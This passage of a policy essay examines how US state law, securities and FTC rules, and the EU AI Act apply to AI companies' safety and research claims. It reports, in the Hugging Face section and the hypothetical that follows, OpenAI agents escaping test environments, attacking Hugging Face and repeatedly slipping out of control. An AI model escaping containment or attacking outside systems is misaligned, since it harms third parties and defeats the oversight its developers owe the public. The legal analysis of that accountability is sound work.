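The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty appears to have followed. In September the Midas Project made another allegation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI had promised, in a newer framework published in May, to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company again said it was confident that it had complied. This allegation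 is simpler than the first because anyone can look for a tier in the published documents. OpenAI may argue, however, that the framework did not require it to publish the tiers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government power to check them. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much the law depends on those checks. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Those states may therefore face the same problem.

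### Older laws and the Hugging Face attack

California's biggest case against OpenAI relies on older law. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under it, companies have to report an incident mainly when it kills or injures someone, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

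California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law on its opening page. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and has since told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

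The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can count each misleading communication separately, so more than 400 violations could cost a company more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. Florida used a similar law when it sued OpenAI in June over harm from ChatGPT. The suit's ten claims include four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Both states are suing over safety.

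### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on documents that the public never sees. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, including the test results. It must also give information to businesses that build on the model and publish a summary of its training data. For the most powerful models, usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations, the company must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

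Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand the technical file and further information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

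This lets officials check a published test score against the company's own records, but readers of a blog post have no right to see those records. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore be unable to ask about an internal model that has produced hundreds of proofs until the company offers it to customers.

### Two statements under the same laws

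Suppose a company publishes two sentences. The first is "our model solved ten open problems", although other people had already published solutions to all ten. The second is "our model poses no serious risk", although the company's own testers have twice seen the model escape from its test environment.

| Law | "Our model solved ten open problems" | "Our model poses no serious risk" |
|---|---|---|
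| US securities law | Applies if the error matters to investors and the company tells them in connection with share sales | Applies on the same terms, and the error is more likely to matter |
| FTC rules | Apply mainly if the company uses the claim to sell a product | Apply if the company is reassuring customers, and require evidence beforehand |
| SB 53 | Does not apply | Applies if the sentence refers to catastrophic risk, unless the company spoke reasonably and in good faith |
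| EU AI Act | The Commission can ask for test results once the model is on the EU market | The Commission can ask for the risk assessment and test the model |

The first sentence is plainly false, like Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems, yet the company might face no legal consequences. If the sentence appeared only on a research page and the company corrected it within a day, a shareholder would have trouble proving a loss. The result would be different if the company told investors that the ten solutions showed its AI could replace human researchers, and raised money on that basis.

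The second sentence is vaguer but legally riskier. The company could call it an opinion, but an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out known facts that undercut it, such as the testers' reports. Those reports would also make it hard to argue that the statement was reasonable. If the company had run no tests, it might still have spoken in good faith, but a court could find it unreasonable to reassure people without checking.

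Anthropic's statement in August that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2" is a harder case. It appeared in a risk report and concerned a warning threshold, so SB 53 could well apply. METR's review suggests that the statement was misleading, but Anthropic's private estimate was below 2, so the good-faith exemption would probably protect the company.

### Whether the law should go further

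Legislators could close the gap by making companies liable for any misleading claim about a research result, but the constitutional protection of free speech makes this difficult in the United States. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. Governments have much more power over fraud and misleading advertising, but a post about a theorem can be both an advertisement and a contribution to mathematics. In 2013 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a drug company's lawsuit over conclusions in a scientific article, because it regarded conclusions on an unsettled scientific question as closer to opinion than fact.

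Companies also challenge disclosure laws in court. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)).

Courts would be poorly suited to settling many of these disputes. A court would have to define the main result of each of ten research problems, and hear experts on each, to decide whether OpenAI's phrase "no progress on the main result" was misleading. OpenAI changed the sentence soon after mathematicians complained, whereas a lawsuit could have taken years.

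A wider duty could also lead companies to say less. Under SB 53, a company already takes a legal risk when it discusses catastrophe in an interview, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. The law limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Research announcements have no such disclosure requirement. If companies faced penalties for every inaccurate detail, more announcements might give as little detail as the December statement on cryptography.

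A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could require a company that uses a research result to sell shares or a product to state how many problems it tried, what all the attempts cost and what people contributed. This would extend the existing rule against half-truths, and courts would check numbers and records instead of the history of sphere packing. Researchers could still post freely about their work. Some companies would respond by leaving their proofs out of sales material, but the public would lose little as long as they still published the papers. The rule would not have saved Stephen Miller's citation, and mathematicians would still have to enforce citation standards themselves.
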